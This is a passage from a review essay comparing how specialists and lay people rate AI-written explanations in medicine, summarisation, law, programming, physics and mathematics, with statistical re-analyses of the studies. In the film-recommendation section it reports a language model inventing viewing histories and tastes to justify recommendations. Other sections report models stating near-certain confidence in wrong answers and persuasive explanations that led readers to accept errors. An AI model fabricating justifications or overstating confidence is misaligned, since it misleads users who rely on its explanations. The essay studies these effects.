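The beginner readily rejected the chatbot's answers, even though they were more than twice as long as the physicians' (a median of 186 words against 77). The beginner also found more errors than the advanced evaluator, so the number found did not rise steadily with experience. Krichevsky and colleagues point out that the expert found the most errors, but this was also true for the physicians' answers, where the evaluators sometimes counted an omission as an error. The gap between chatbot and physicians was 40 percentage points for the beginner and 39 for the expert, so on these figures the expert was stricter but no better at separating the two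 sources.

Only one person rated the answers at each of the three experience levels, so differences between their ratings could reflect experience or individual habits. Their agreement on which answers contained errors had an alpha of only 0.49. Of the 210 chatbot answers they rated, they recognised 209 as AI-written, so their preferences may partly reflect their opinions of chatbots.

Some of the errors were also glaring enough for a first-year doctor to catch. ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and called the insulin product Actrapid a painkiller. The beginner was a non-specialist only in clinical pharmacology, so the result is weak evidence of how a patient would have rated the same answers.

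Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, had oncologists and cancer patients rate GPT-4's answers to patients' messages. The messages came from 4,257 text consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China. Some consultations were about education, such as what a scan result meant, and others were about medical decisions, such as which treatment to choose. Three other oncologists rated the answers' accuracy, and 20 cancer patients rated their trustworthiness, with two patients rating each consultation. Both panels rated empathy.

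| | Education: physicians | Education: GPT-4 | Decisions: physicians | Decisions: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate, according to oncologists | 95.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| At least moderately trustworthy, according to patients | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| Great or excellent empathy, according to oncologists | 6.4% | 76.2% | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Great or excellent empathy, according to patients | 61.6% | 56.8% | 70.3% | 16.9% |

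The patients trusted GPT-4 as much as they trusted the physicians on education, but far less on decisions. Their lower trust on decisions would reflect good judgement if GPT-4 were weaker there, as Bai and colleagues conclude, but the oncologists' own accuracy ratings do not fit that explanation well. On education, the oncologists found errors in 180 of GPT-4's answers and 117 of the physicians'. (The paper reports this difference as non-significant, with p = 0.39, but a chi-square test on its published counts gives p < 0.001.) On decisions, they found errors in 59 of GPT-4's answers and 38 of the physicians', which is a smaller gap even after allowing for the smaller number of consultations.

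Errors probably don't explain the patients' ratings. Many of the consultations were with existing patients, whose history the doctors knew, while GPT-4 had only the messages. General advice on diet may be accurate but of little use to someone in chemotherapy who asks about nausea. The patients found 65% of GPT-4's answers on decisions at least moderately complete, compared with 88% of the physicians'. The oncologists saw no such gap. The patients may have been better than the oncologists at noticing when an answer didn't address the person who had asked.

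The empathy ratings are even harder to reconcile with the idea that surface cues mislead only non-specialists, because here such cues may have misled the specialists. The oncologists thought GPT-4 was much more empathetic than the physicians were, and the patients disagreed, most of all on decisions. Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's long answers, which included words of comfort and lifestyle tips, gave the oncologists a false impression of empathy, while patients struggled to find the main point in them.

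### Crowdworkers and experts on news summaries

SummEval is a much larger public set of ratings, but for summaries instead of explanations. It contains 1,600 summaries of news articles, written by 16 systems that are older than today's language models. Five crowdworkers and three people with a background in summarisation research scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

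*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares the median crowd score with the median expert score. Agreement (alpha) was hardly better than chance for coherence (0.02) and relevance (0.06), and was negative for consistency (−0.35) and fluency (−0.39).

Alpha can be negative even when two groups rank the summaries in a similar order, because it also counts differences in the level of their scores as disagreement. The experts' median score for fluency was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion. One of the LLM judges in the same study had an alpha of −0.38 with the experts on fluency, although its ranking of the summaries correlated positively with theirs (0.25). The crowd's ranking may also correlate modestly with the experts', despite the negative alpha.

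The evidence for a halo effect is stronger. Haldar and colleagues also treated a group's scores on two criteria as if they came from two raters, to test whether the scores moved together. The average alpha across pairs of criteria was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. The experts' scores did move together for coherence and relevance (0.52) and for consistency and fluency (0.43), but the alphas for their other pairs were slightly negative. The crowd's alphas were all between 0.36 and 0.57, so the crowdworkers came close to repeating one overall score across the four criteria.

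One summary in the collection shows why the criteria need separate scores. The original football article reported that the former player Paul Merson had mocked Andros Townsend for coming on as a late substitute, but the summary wrongly identified Merson as the substitute. The experts' median scores for the summary were 3 for fluency and 1 for consistency.

SummEval reported that crowdworkers initially agreed with one another more than experts did, with alphas of 0.49 and 0.41 respectively. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after they corrected their scores in a second round. The crowdworkers' higher initial agreement resembles the earlier example of two raters who agree perfectly because they both judge a text by how smoothly it reads.

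The experts in SummEval knew about summaries but not particularly about the articles' subjects, such as football or politics, and all the raters had the article to check against. Their advantage was therefore closer to practice in rating than to subject knowledge. Careful instructions may substitute for some of that practice. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of people who sort texts into categories by a written rule, reports that attentive non-experts disagreed with the original expert labels no more than they disagreed with one another.

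Averaging can also help when individual lay raters are inconsistent, but it does not remove a mistake that most of them share. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares ratings of emotional support from language models on three scales, named Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Pairs of lay raters agreed at only 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, while pairs of experts agreed at 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40, though the comparison is rough because the lay figures use a different coefficient. Yet the average lay score agreed with the average expert score at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, so the lay raters were partly responding to the same thing as the experts. In SummEval, by contrast, even the median of five crowdworkers' scores had almost nothing in common with the experts' scores.

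### Law, code and mathematics

Outside medicine, few studies have both groups rate the same model-written explanations. In law, *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that lay people favoured a language model's legal advice over lawyers' advice, even though they could tell the two apart. No lawyers rated the advice, so the study cannot show whether the lay people preferred worse answers. The researchers also did not match the texts for length or complexity. They point out that lawyers tend to hedge and present both sides, so lay people may have wanted a definite answer more than a fluent one.

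*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports a parallel to Szymanski's result. It gave language models questions about contracts that earlier researchers had asked both lay people and legal professionals. Most models' answers were closer to those of the lay people, who thought that hidden fees were unfair but that the contract was still enforceable. The study measured the models' opinions, not anyone's ratings, but it suggests that lay people might find a model's legal explanation convincing partly because it matches what they already believe.

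Non-specialists can also grade legal answers consistently if they have something to check them against. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers marked a model's answers to legal questions against the official answers and the relevant documents. Their Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.88. They consider the task feasible without specialised legal expertise because it mostly involved comparing two texts. Grading would be much harder for a member of the public who has only the model's answer.

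In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), five learners with one year of programming experience and five with three years rated a language model's explanations of bugs in 30 student programs. One student had tried to generate the Fibonacci sequence but stored every new number in the first slot of a list. The model's explanation identified the faulty line and gave the correction. Raters also saw the corrected program and a failed test, and did not know that a language model had written the explanations.

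The one-year group gave higher ratings on all five criteria, including accuracy. The three-year group distinguished more between commercial and openly available models, especially on conciseness and relevance. The researchers attribute these differences to critical thinking that comes with experience. That is plausible for the second result, but the one-year group may have been more lenient. The study included only programs in which the models had found the bug, so many of the explanations were probably right and may have deserved high accuracy scores. With five people in each group, a couple of generous raters could also account for much of the difference in ratings.

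In mathematics, the nearest comparison uses proofs written by students. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, had graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants grade 30 submissions to a five-part proof problem, using a marking scheme. One grader from each group marked each submission. The two graders gave the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time, but only 70% of the time on one part. They often disagreed because one of them had missed an error, and the graduates missed errors too. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they may overstate the agreement.

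Mistakes may also be easier to find in a student's proof than in a language model's, which can be fluent even where it is wrong. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of the quality of language models' proofs, proposes an experiment that would fill this gap. Groups ranging from school students to research mathematicians would compare the same proofs, and researchers would examine how the groups' ratings differ. The study's own measures of quality deliberately don't take the reader into account, though it acknowledges that what counts as simple or sufficiently detailed depends on who is reading.

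### The specialist as the standard

Most of these studies count disagreement with the specialists as a mistake by the non-specialists. This is circular if the aim is to find out whether specialists judge better, because non-specialists can't score higher than specialists and lose marks when they correctly reject a specialist's error.

Szymanski's figures for dietetics show how serious the problem is. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and treat the percentages as agreement between individual raters. If two raters each pick the better answer with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

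$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If dietitians agree with each other 75% of the time, this then implies that each is right about 85% of the time. The judge agrees with them 64% of the time, which implies that it is right about 70% of the time. The lay users could also be right 70% of the time, if they share enough of the judge's mistakes to agree with it on 80% of the pairs.

But the same figures fit a world in which the lay users are the better raters and the dietitians share mistakes from their training:

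| | Dietitians are better | Lay users are better |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians choose the better answer | 85% | 68% |
| Judge chooses the better answer | 70% | 90% |
| Lay users choose the better answer | 70% | 88% |
| Dietitians agree with one another | 75% | 75% |
| Judge agrees with dietitians | 64% | 64% |
| Judge agrees with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Lay users agree with dietitians | 64% | 63% |

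Szymanski and colleagues did not report the figure in the last row. It would barely have helped, since it differs by only one percentage point between the two worlds. The world in which lay users know more about diabetes than dietitians do is far-fetched, but people would reject it because of what they know about dietitians' training, not because of the agreement figures.

The problem is worse when the criterion has no clear right answer. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses as its reference the median rating of three communication experts, who all co-wrote the paper. It nevertheless warns against treating expert ratings as ground truth, because the experts sometimes had reasonable disagreements. It isn't obvious that an oncologist's rating of the empathy in a message to a cancer patient should count for more than a patient's.

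A specialist's verdict on correctness is much more useful with a reason that someone else can check. If a specialist objects that one of ChatGPT's answers about drugs calls Actrapid a painkiller when it is insulin, anyone can look that up, but readers have to take an overall score of 2 on trust.

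## Experiments in which the correct answer is known

If researchers establish which explanations are correct before anyone rates them, they can score specialists and non-specialists against the same standard. They can also check whether raters who approve an incorrect explanation approve nearly every explanation.

The strength of the test depends on how the researchers established the correct answer. The official answer to an exam question is a firm standard. The verdicts of a panel of physicians are a weaker one because they are still specialists' opinions, although the panel gave them before the experiment began.

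### Measuring sensitivity and leniency

Signal detection theory, a statistical theory of how people tell a signal from background noise, measures sensitivity and leniency separately. It assumes that every explanation gives the rater an impression of correctness, and the rater approves the explanation if this impression is strong enough. The strength of the impression follows a bell curve, with a higher average for correct explanations than for incorrect ones.

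Let $H$ be the share of correct explanations that a rater approves, and $F$ the share of incorrect ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the rater's threshold for approval, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A negative criterion means that the rater is lenient.

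A rater who approves 84% of correct explanations and 16% of incorrect ones has a $d'$ of about 2 and a criterion of 0. One who approves 90% of both cannot tell them apart ($d'$ of 0) and is lenient (criterion of −1.28).

A rater's criterion can change while their sensitivity stays the same, for example if they come to expect more errors. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how well language models recognise AI-written text, told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, which should change their criterion but not their sensitivity.

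### Lay people and medical answers

Shekar and colleagues (preprint 2024; *NEJM AI* 2025) took 150 patients' questions from an online health service and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians then judged whether each answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They picked 30 of each, added 30 answers written by doctors, and ran three experiments with about 100 lay people in each. Each participant saw ten randomly chosen answers.

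In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them:

| | High-accuracy GPT-3 | Low-accuracy GPT-3 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

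For GPT-3's answers, $d' = z(0.95) - z(0.87)$, or about 0.52, and the criterion is about −1.39. The participants were weak at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones and approved most of both. A $d'$ of 0.52 implies that they would have picked the accurate answer about 64% of the time if they had compared it with an inaccurate one. For comparison, *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reports an average $d'$ of 1.08 for people who marked biased words in news text, and describes that ability as limited.

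This estimate of $d'$ is rough. There were about 320 ratings of each kind of answer, so given sampling error alone, the true $d'$ could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8. The percentages also pool everyone's ratings, so if some raters are much more lenient than others, the estimate understates the typical rater's sensitivity.

An answer could be labelled "low accuracy" without being false. It got this label if one physician said "yes" and three said "maybe", so a lay person who called it valid wasn't necessarily wrong. The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers, which may have made them stricter. Lay people might judge plainly false answers more accurately.

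The participants' leniency is easier to defend than it looks. If a share $\pi$ of the explanations is correct, a rater who wants to be right as often as possible should set the criterion at

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If all the doctors' answers and high-accuracy answers were correct, two thirds of the answers in the experiment were correct. The best criterion for someone with a $d'$ of 0.52 would then be −1.34, very close to the participants' −1.39. The match is partly luck because nobody had told them the proportion. But people who can hardly tell good answers from bad ones should approve nearly all of them if most are good. The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, though, and following bad medical advice can be much worse than ignoring good advice, which would justify a stricter criterion.

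Length and readability cannot easily explain the results. The high-accuracy answers averaged 44 words, the low-accuracy answers 40 and the doctors' answers 47, and neither length nor a standard readability score differed significantly. But the readability formula uses only the length of words and sentences, so it misses typing errors such as "circulaiton", which appears in one doctor's advice on taping fingers. Participants said they understood the doctors' answers less well, so clumsy writing may have lowered opinions of them, much as dry writing seems to have lowered opinions of Feustel's templates. However, clarity can't explain why the low-accuracy answers did nearly as well as the high-accuracy ones, since participants found both easy to understand.

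In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, as expected by chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the third experiment, participants trusted the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers more when the label named a doctor as the author than when it named an AI. The label had no clear effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers.

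### Physics students and a stirred glass of water

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, tested 102 first- and second-year physics students, who had some knowledge of the subject. They gave the students three mechanics questions, each with one correct answer that the researchers had written and three flawed answers from ChatGPT. They told the students that ChatGPT had written all four answers, so general distrust of chatbots could not favour the correct one. Students rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria, which the researchers combined into one score for scientific accuracy and another for language. The analysis covers 97 of the students.

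The easiest question was whether a solid or a hollow cylinder of the same mass and radius would reach the bottom of a slope first. The solid one does, because its mass lies closer to its axis, so less of its energy goes into spinning. One ChatGPT answer was the hollow cylinder, and another was the solid one but with the reason backwards.

Students gave the correct answer 4.03 for accuracy. The average for all four answers was 2.59, which implies about 2.1 for ChatGPT's three. Scores for language were much closer, at 4.07 for the correct answer and about 3.6 for ChatGPT's. The students also clearly favoured the correct answer to the second question, which was about waves. So they could tell correct physics from incorrect, at least on these two topics. But most of them had seen the cylinder question and its solution a few weeks earlier and may have remembered the solution.

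The hardest question, which was new to most of the raters, was why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water collect in the middle when someone stirs the water. Friction slows the water near the bottom, which sets up a second, weaker current. This current carries the scraps inwards along the bottom, then rises through the centre.

ChatGPT's most successful answer was that stirring pushes the scraps up, and that they then sink because they are heavier than water and come to rest in the middle "due to the natural balancing of the currents". This doesn't explain why they end up in the middle instead of at the edge. Like the bad explanations in Weisberg's experiments, it partly restates what it should explain.

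The abstract's claim that students rated this answer as highly as the correct one is true for language but not for accuracy, where the correct answer scored slightly higher (p = 0.01 in the paper's own test).

Before they saw any answers, students estimated how many points out of six they would have earned on each question in an exam. On the two easier questions, those who expected more points generally saw a larger gap in accuracy between the correct answer and ChatGPT's. On the hardest question, the gap hardly depended on what students expected. Physics staff who tried out the survey saw larger gaps than the students, although on at least one question only three of them rated all the answers. This fits the suspicion that non-specialists mark answers down less for incorrect content, but people's estimates of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for a test.

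Dahlkemper and colleagues also checked how far writing quality could explain the accuracy scores. They calculated how much of the variation in these scores went with which answer the students were rating, then repeated the calculation after allowing for the students' language scores:

| Question | Variation explained by the answer | After allowing for language |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling cylinders | 53% | 46% |
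| Waves | 49% | 26% |
| Stirred water | 57% | 43% |

The students were therefore responding to more than the writing. Dahlkemper and colleagues conclude from the lower figures that good writing makes an answer seem more accurate. That may be true, but an answer that seems accurate may also seem better written. The students gave the language scores, and half of each score was for comprehensibility. A student who noticed that an explanation made no sense would probably have marked it down for comprehensibility too. The physics staff gave ChatGPT's answers lower language scores than the students did, which suggests that a halo effect can start from correctness as well as from style. If so, the adjusted figures understate how well the students recognised the correct answers.

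### Programmers who could check the code

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), twelve programmers, eleven of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They preferred the human answers 65% of the time, although people often cite the study as evidence that programmers prefer ChatGPT's. On average, the participants rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21. They also found the human answers more concise and more useful.

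The study used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, which answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Participants failed to recognise a worrying 39.34% of the incorrect answers, even though they could run the code and search the web. They weren't allowed to look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. Someone who rejected every answer would have missed no errors, so this figure doesn't measure participants' sensitivity, which also depends on how often they doubted correct answers.

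Kabir and colleagues also report that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were wrong. Participants who ignored correctness would have ended up with a similar figure, because 63% of all ChatGPT's answers were wrong. The 77% is consistent with 17 wrong answers out of 22, compared with about 14 expected if participants ignored correctness. The study doesn't show that errors made ChatGPT's answers more attractive, though there is no sign that participants favoured ChatGPT mainly where it was right.

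Six participants blamed their lack of expertise for the errors they had missed, and seven said ChatGPT's clear and thorough explanations had convinced them. The researchers found no significant relationship between knowing a topic and missing errors in it, but a study of twelve people could easily fail to detect one. Participants recognised which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, so distrust of chatbots may explain part of their preference for the human answers.

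### Film recommendations with invented reasons

In some experiments, even a specialist could not tell from the text whether an explanation was true. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) used a program that recommends films by linking them to ones a person has already watched. It might recommend *Dark Water* to someone who has watched *Interstellar* because both are dramas. A language model then explained the recommendation to the user.

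For one set of explanations, the researchers gave the model the actual link between the films. For another, they gave it neither the link nor the person's viewing history, and asked for an explanation that would make the system more transparent to a layperson. In this set, the model tended to invent a viewing history or a favourite genre. For three more sets, they gave it the viewing history but not the link.

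Each of the 216 participants saw explanations from only one set and answered questions about qualities such as satisfaction, transparency and persuasiveness. The explanations without any real information had the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, and those that used the actual link had the lowest, 3.12.

Length may explain this. The explanations that used the actual link were the shortest, usually a single sentence of about 28 words, and longer explanations were generally rated higher (correlation 0.458). The three sets that drew on the viewing history scored between 3.49 and 3.57, so the short explanations stand out more than the invented ones.

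Participants were also judging recommendations for someone else, so they could not check an invented taste against their own. None of the questions was about whether the explanation was true. The experiment shows that an explanation can score well without any basis in fact, but not that people overlooked falsehoods they could have found. Still, of the six statements they rated, participants agreed most with the statement that the explanation would help them notice wrong recommendations.

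### Newer models and rarer errors

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 made many more mistakes than current models do, and some were crude. Newer models still make errors in specialised subjects. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on problems from a graduate economics exam, and the best got about one in six wrong.

Lay people's approval would filter out few of the best model's errors. If they approved 95% of its correct answers and 87% of its incorrect ones, as Shekar's participants did with GPT-3, 15.4% of the answers they approved would be wrong, compared with 16.6% of all its answers.

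The remaining errors can also be hard to spot from surface cues. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an Apple model that runs on the user's device. When asked, the model reported an average confidence of about 99%, and its reported confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Answer length was no better on factual questions. On reasoning problems, length helped somewhat, apparently because the model wrote more when a problem was harder. If so, a reader who took length as a sign of quality would have favoured answers that were more likely to be wrong.

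Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people on a newer model, DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, who knew some science but not enough to solve most of the problems, which came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each participant judged eight of R1's answers, four correct and four incorrect, and earned 25 cents for every right judgement. Five groups of 25 saw different material along with the answers. The last two columns below follow from the percentages by the formulas for $d'$ and $c$:

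| Material shown | Accepted correct answers | Accepted incorrect answers | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and that the model's reasoning merely persuaded them. The sensitivity measures do not support this contrast. People who saw the full reasoning were at least as sensitive as those who saw both sides of the argument, but they were also more lenient. With only about 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers per group, even the largest difference in $d'$ could be due to chance.

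The participants who saw an argument for the answer, which is the kind of explanation chatbots usually give, were about as sensitive as Shekar's lay people but much less lenient. They may have been less lenient because they earned money for being right, or because half the answers they saw were wrong.

Knowing the subject seems to have helped people judge the answers. Among those who saw only the argument for the answer, people who said they already knew the solution judged 76.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 61.0% for those who thought they could solve the problem with more time and 51.2%, hardly better than guessing, for those who could not solve it. Accuracy did not fall steadily among people who saw both sides (61.5%, 64.0% and 56.7%, in the same order). Some of these percentages may come from as few as 11 or 13 judgements, so the exact figures mean little.

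People's ratings of helpfulness did not reliably show whether the material improved their judgement. They called the argument for the answer helpful 83% of the time, although it did not make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and called the full reasoning helpful 56.5% of the time. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%).

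Explanations can also raise confidence with little gain in accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but increased their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a larger problem on general-knowledge questions. When the model gave an explanation without sources, people answered correctly 78.2% of the time if the model was right and 17.2% of the time if it was wrong. If everyone who answered incorrectly when the model was wrong was following it, people accepted its wrong answers slightly more often (82.8%) than its right ones (78.2%). Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong.

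Explanations had a better effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the model's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and corrected it 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With an explanation from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, higher than with explanations written by experts, though people still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors. Explanations may have helped because LSAT questions test reasoning about a passage, and people can check an explanation against that passage.

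Specialists also miss subtle errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. These rates give a $d'$ of about 1.13 and a criterion of −0.72, if failing to object counts as approval. The experts were about twice as sensitive as Shekar's lay people, though on a very different task, and they were also lenient. They caught 55% of the planted ratings that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off.

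Specialists may also miss errors because they aren't looking for them. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts reviewed a model's answers to research questions. At first, at most three mentioned any one type of made-up information. One expert noticed a false citation only because it got the expert's own name wrong. When the researchers gave them a list of possible errors, five found made-up citation details.

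## How far specialists agree, and what biases them

Many studies so far treat specialists' ratings as the truth, or close to it. Shekar and colleagues, for example, used four physicians' ratings to class GPT-3's medical answers as high or low accuracy. The physicians knew that a model had written the answers, and another experiment in the paper suggests that this may have affected their ratings.

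### Physicians who knew the source

Three of the four physicians later rated doctors' answers to the same 150 questions. They rated GPT-3's answers much lower than the doctors' for accuracy (p < 0.001), and lower for completeness and strength.

Six other physicians from the same institutions then rated both kinds of answer without knowing the source. Three saw the doctor's answer to 75 of the questions and GPT-3's answer to the other 75, and the remaining three saw the reverse. Their ratings of GPT-3 and the doctors did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.23), completeness or strength.

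Shekar and colleagues conclude that physicians are biased against answers they know to be AI-generated. They may be right, but they compared two small groups of different physicians. The three who knew the source might have scored GPT-3's answers lower than the other six did even without knowing it. The tests compared scores for 150 answers of each kind, so the tiny p-value applies to these three physicians' scores and is only weak evidence about physicians in general. The three also rated GPT-3's answers in an earlier round than the doctors' answers, so their standards could have changed in between, whereas the other six saw both kinds mixed together.

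Even if knowing the source did lower the ratings, the lower ratings could be more accurate. A physician who knows that a model wrote an answer may read it more carefully and find real errors. To distinguish this from prejudice, researchers would have to randomly assign source labels to answers already known to be right or wrong. Prejudice would lower approval of both kinds of answer, while careful reading would mainly lower approval of the wrong ones.

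### Why specialists disagree

Dietitians chose the same answer 75% of the time in Szymanski's study, and AI specialists hardly agreed at all on correctness in Feustel's (an alpha of 0.02). Specialists can disagree because one of them has made a mistake, because they apply different standards, or because the question has no settled answer, and an agreement figure doesn't show which of these is the reason.

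Mistakes are easiest to isolate in mathematics, where a proof is normally either right or wrong. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges mark 5,062 proofs of competition problems by language models as correct or incorrect. Written guidelines specified which omissions a correct proof could contain, so judges had much less room to apply different standards. Two judges marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these.

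About 43% of the proofs in the collection were correct, so two judges who randomly guessed "correct" at that rate would have disagreed 49% of the time. The judges disagreed 9.6% of the time, which gives an alpha of roughly 0.80. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from an error one judge had overlooked.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, using the same formula as the earlier calculation for the dietitians. The formula assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent, but both judges are likely to miss a subtle error and so agree on the wrong verdict. For most of the project, judges also saw a language model's list of possible problems with each proof, so both could have missed a problem that the list left out. The true error rate may therefore be higher than 5%.

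Physicians agree much less. In HealthBench, a large collection of conversations in which language models answer health questions, physicians marked whether each answer met criteria on matters such as emergency referrals. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The physicians said "yes" 77% of the time, so chance alone would have produced disagreement in about 35% of cases. Alpha is therefore only about 0.36.

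Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and the criterion they were applying accounted for another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians' inconsistent reactions to particular cases. This is too high, because the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad answers that the physicians agreed about. The disagreement rate implies that disagreement still makes up about 60% of the total variation.

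Unsettled medical questions do not seem to be the main cause. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Medical uncertainty made no difference to whether physicians disagreed, perhaps because they can agree that a good answer to an unsettled question should admit that it is unsettled. When a conversation leaves out important details about a patient, though, each physician has to guess them or decide whether the model should have asked. Better-written test cases would therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since these labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

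Different standards also had a small effect. Physicians disagreed somewhat more over criteria that required a value judgement, but the wording of the criteria and the length of the answers together explained only 1.2% of the variation.

Inconsistency in each physician's own judgements could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure this because no physician judged the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

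Measured agreement can also be low because scores cluster at one end of the scale. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated language models' management advice from 1 to 5. The average correlation between two experts' scores was only 0.158, but their average score was about 4.5 on at least two of the criteria. When raters give nearly everything a 4 or a 5, the scores vary so little that the correlation can be low even if the raters mostly agree.

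At the other extreme, experts who compared AI-written literature reviews for *LitReview Arena* (2026) had an agreement score of 0.861 on overall usefulness. *LitReview Arena* takes this as a sign that the experts were responding to real quality. But it also reports that two LLM judges agreed closely with each other even where they matched the experts poorly, and attributes this to a shared preference for polish. Experts can share preferences too, so their agreement alone doesn't show that they were responding to quality.

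### Who counts as a specialist

Many studies recruit specialists by asking people whether they are specialists. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared three groups of annotators, who read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant several people, one specific person, or an unspecified person of some type, as in "any expert worth their salt".

| Group | Number of people | Correct |
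|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who declared expertise in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowdworkers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students | 7 | 80.8% |

The crowdworkers who declared expertise did no better than the others. Hartmann suspects that the label was the problem. Prolific, the recruitment site, let people list "English language" as a skill, and Hartmann took this to mean linguistics. But the crowdworkers were all native English speakers, so many could have honestly claimed the skill without having studied linguistics.

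Hartmann chose the local students for their strong performance in linguistics classes, and they scored highest even though nearly all of them spoke English as a second language. This suggests that a record of relevant work predicts how well raters will do better than what they report about themselves. However, there were only seven students, so their lead over the crowdworkers could be due to chance (p = 0.104), and two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped them.

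Interpreting pronouns is a different task from rating explanations, but studies of both can have the same recruitment problem. Participants in Eriksson's meaningless-equation experiment also reported their own degrees. If some of a study's "specialists" lack real expertise, the difference between specialists and non-specialists will look smaller than it is.

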